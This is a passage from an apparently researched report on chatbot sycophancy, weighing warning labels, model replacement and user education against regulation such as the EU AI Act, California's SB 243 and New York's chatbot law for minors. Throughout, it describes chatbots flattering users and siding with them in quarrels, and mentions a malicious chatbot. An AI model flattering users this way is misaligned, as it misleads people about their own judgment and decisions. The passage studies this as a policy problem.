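| Flattery or harm label added (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues) | Belief in being right | 0.08 or 0.09 standard deviations lower, not significant |

(The 0.11 is half of the 0.22 standard deviations by which the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap between people with opposite leanings, and it assumes that both sides moved equally.)

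The effect of replacing the model depends heavily on the replacement. A critical chatbot changes people's judgment of themselves far more than a label is likely to, but people may not want one, and criticism can be as undeserved as praise. The effect of switching to an ordinary chatbot is only slightly larger than the estimate for a label, and the two estimates cover different topics and outcomes. These experiments don't show that replacing the model does much more than labelling it to change someone's mind in a single conversation.

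The better reasons for replacing a model are that the new one reaches people who never read warning banners, and that its answers can include the other person's point of view, which a label can't supply. A new model can also improve accuracy, as Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle suggests. People working on the puzzle needed examples that didn't depend on their guess, and a warning wouldn't have provided any.

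### Can education displace regulation?

User education might also do harm by making stronger measures seem unnecessary. *The i-frame and the s-frame* (Chater and Loewenstein, 2023) makes this argument about public policy in general. The *i-frame* treats a social problem as a matter of individual behaviour, while the *s-frame* looks to the rules and institutions within which people act. A leaflet on healthy eating is an i-frame remedy, and a sugar tax is an s-frame one. Chater and Loewenstein are behavioural scientists who spent much of their careers on i-frame remedies and now think this was a mistake.

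They argue, in part, that these remedies have small effects, citing an analysis of 126 trials by two American government "nudge units", which try to change people's choices without bans or taxes. The average effect was 1.4%, compared with 8.7% in trials published in academic journals, mostly because journals had selectively published successes. Research on AI training may have the same problem, since many trials are small and the strongest claims often come from a single experiment.

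Chater and Loewenstein's more serious worry is that remedies aimed at individuals (i-frame) reduce support for remedies that change the system (s-frame). In one set of experiments, telling people about a nudge towards green energy made them less willing to support a carbon tax. In Japan, households randomly assigned to report what they did to save energy then supported a carbon tax less than other households did. A review of many such studies found a negative but small effect on support for policy. Chater and Loewenstein add that companies opposed to regulation have long promoted individual remedies, which rarely threaten their business.

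Chater and Loewenstein's article was published with replies, which they answer in *Where next for behavioral public policy?* (2023). They say that Cass Sunstein, Richard Thaler and Michael Hallsworth, all prominent supporters of nudging, thought its concerns were misplaced or exaggerated. Sunstein dismissed the argument about corporate interests as a conspiracy theory. Chater and Loewenstein reply that companies don't need to conspire, because each can lobby for its own interests independently.

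In a reply that bears more directly on AI literacy, Ralph Hertwig proposes "boosts", which build people's skills instead of steering their choices. Chater and Loewenstein doubt that boosts would do much, and cite another reply, in which Kristal and Davidai argue that targeted education almost never changes behaviour. The lasting benefits of the Bihar course are some evidence against this pessimism, but the course took four months of lessons, and its main results concern how people judge information rather than the decisions they make.

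Johnson and Dana warn in their reply that "poor regulation can lay waste to us all", whereas a poor nudge only wastes resources. Chater and Loewenstein agree that caution is necessary, but answer that the worst regulations are often those that powerful interests have written for themselves. Bad regulation is a risk with chatbots too. A badly designed rule against flattery could produce a chatbot that never tells users they are right, and a large company could afford an expensive mandatory audit more easily than a new competitor could.

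The evidence for displacement comes mainly from environmental policy, and the trials of AI training covered here didn't measure whether lessons made people less supportive of regulating AI. This evidence justifies taking care with AI training but doesn't justify ending it. The green-energy experiments also suggest a remedy, because support for a carbon tax rose when researchers told people how little the nudge would achieve. Teachers of AI courses could likewise tell students how modest the benefits of these courses have been.

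### What the law asks

Current laws divide the work in different ways.

| Law | Who must act | Main duties | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 4, as revised in July 2026 | Organisations that provide AI systems or use them professionally | Support AI literacy among staff and others who operate AI for them | Informing |
| California's SB 243, in force since January 2026 | Operators of companion chatbots | Disclose that the chatbot is an AI, remind minors to take breaks, have a protocol for suicidal users | Mostly informing, with some changes to the product |
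| New York's S9051, in force from 1 January 2027 | Companies that offer chatbots to minors | Keep a dozen kinds of unsafe features from under-18s and check users' ages | Changing the product |

The European duty has become weaker. Article 4 of the AI Act originally required organisations to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced this with a duty to take measures that support the development of AI literacy. According to its preamble, a strict obligation didn't suit every organisation and was a particular burden on small ones. The law firm White & Case's briefing *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) notes that companies now face less risk if an individual employee lacks the necessary knowledge. The European Commission and national governments must help,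 for instance with practical examples.

Neither version of Article 4 requires anyone to train the general public. A bank has to support the education of employees who use a chatbot at work, but the article does not require OpenAI to educate someone who asks ChatGPT about a quarrel at home.

Elsewhere, the same regulation is much stricter about the product, banning AI systems that can foreseeably produce fake intimate images of real people unless the provider has reasonable safeguards. Lawmakers could in principle write a similar rule for flattery, but defining the banned output would be much harder.

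California's SB 243 requires a notice when a reasonable person might mistake a companion chatbot for a human. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to an AI and should take a break. The evidence on labels gives little reason to expect these notices to reduce persuasion or flattery, though they may serve other purposes. The law's product requirements are narrower. Operators must have a protocol to keep the chatbot from producing content about suicide and to refer users to crisis services, and they must take reasonable measures to keep sexually explicit material from minors. People injured by a violation can sue.

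California added a stronger law in September 2026. It requires developers to assess the risks their chatbots pose to children, show how they tried to eliminate them, and submit to an independent audit (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The law lets developers choose their method but gives outsiders a way to check it.

New York's law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, goes furthest. Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026) lists pretending to be human, building emotional dependency and encouraging self-harm among the features the law prohibits for minors. The state's attorney general can seek up to $25,000 for a violation, and the public can report companies through a website. LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* adds that providers must offer several ways to check age,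 including at least one that doesn't rely on government identification.

Whether the law covers flattery is less clear. An earlier version of the bill, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), prohibited outputs that "engage in flattery or sycophancy", and AlgeriaTech (2026) reports that the Senate version also named sycophancy. News accounts of the signing don't mention either term. The Assembly version defined neither word, so a developer would have had to guess whether praising a child's good essay was illegal. It did void any contract that shifted a company's liability onto users in exchange for access.

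The strongest requirements in California and New York protect children, which leaves adults mostly with notices and general consumer law. Eight American states are testing general consumer law. Levy reports that they sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults.

### Dividing the work

Developers and users can each do something that the other can't, but the benefits of their efforts don't simply add up. Suppose a chatbot's flattery leads to 100 bad decisions, a better model would prevent 60 of them, and user training would prevent a tenth of whatever remained. Training alone would prevent ten bad decisions, but only four once the developer had fixed the model. It would still prevent ten if the chatbot were malicious and nobody fixed it.

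These invented figures suggest that developers should first fix the problems they can, and that teachers should concentrate on the rest. Courses also need to change as models do, because users who are suspicious of every answer will reject more good ones as a chatbot improves.

Education can also make regulation work better. Trained users may write more useful complaints, as some did about GPT-4o, and voters who understand sycophancy can better judge a law against it. But Ibrahim and colleagues argue in their review of overreliance that education will bring diminishing returns if the systems themselves encourage overreliance. They add that regulators can't enforce limits on overreliance without better ways to measure it.

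Users will still face some risks however the burden of protection is divided. Fraudsters won't submit their chatbots for audit. A charity or political campaign may lawfully use a chatbot to persuade people, and even after it discloses that purpose, each person has to decide whether the cause deserves their money or vote. Better models will make fewer mistakes, but Ibrahim and colleagues point out that those mistakes may be harder to spot because the answers around them will be more convincing.

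Users also have information that no developer can build into a model. Even an honest chatbot can judge a quarrel only from what the user tells it, so it may side with a user who leaves out that they started the shouting, and nobody else in the conversation can correct the account.
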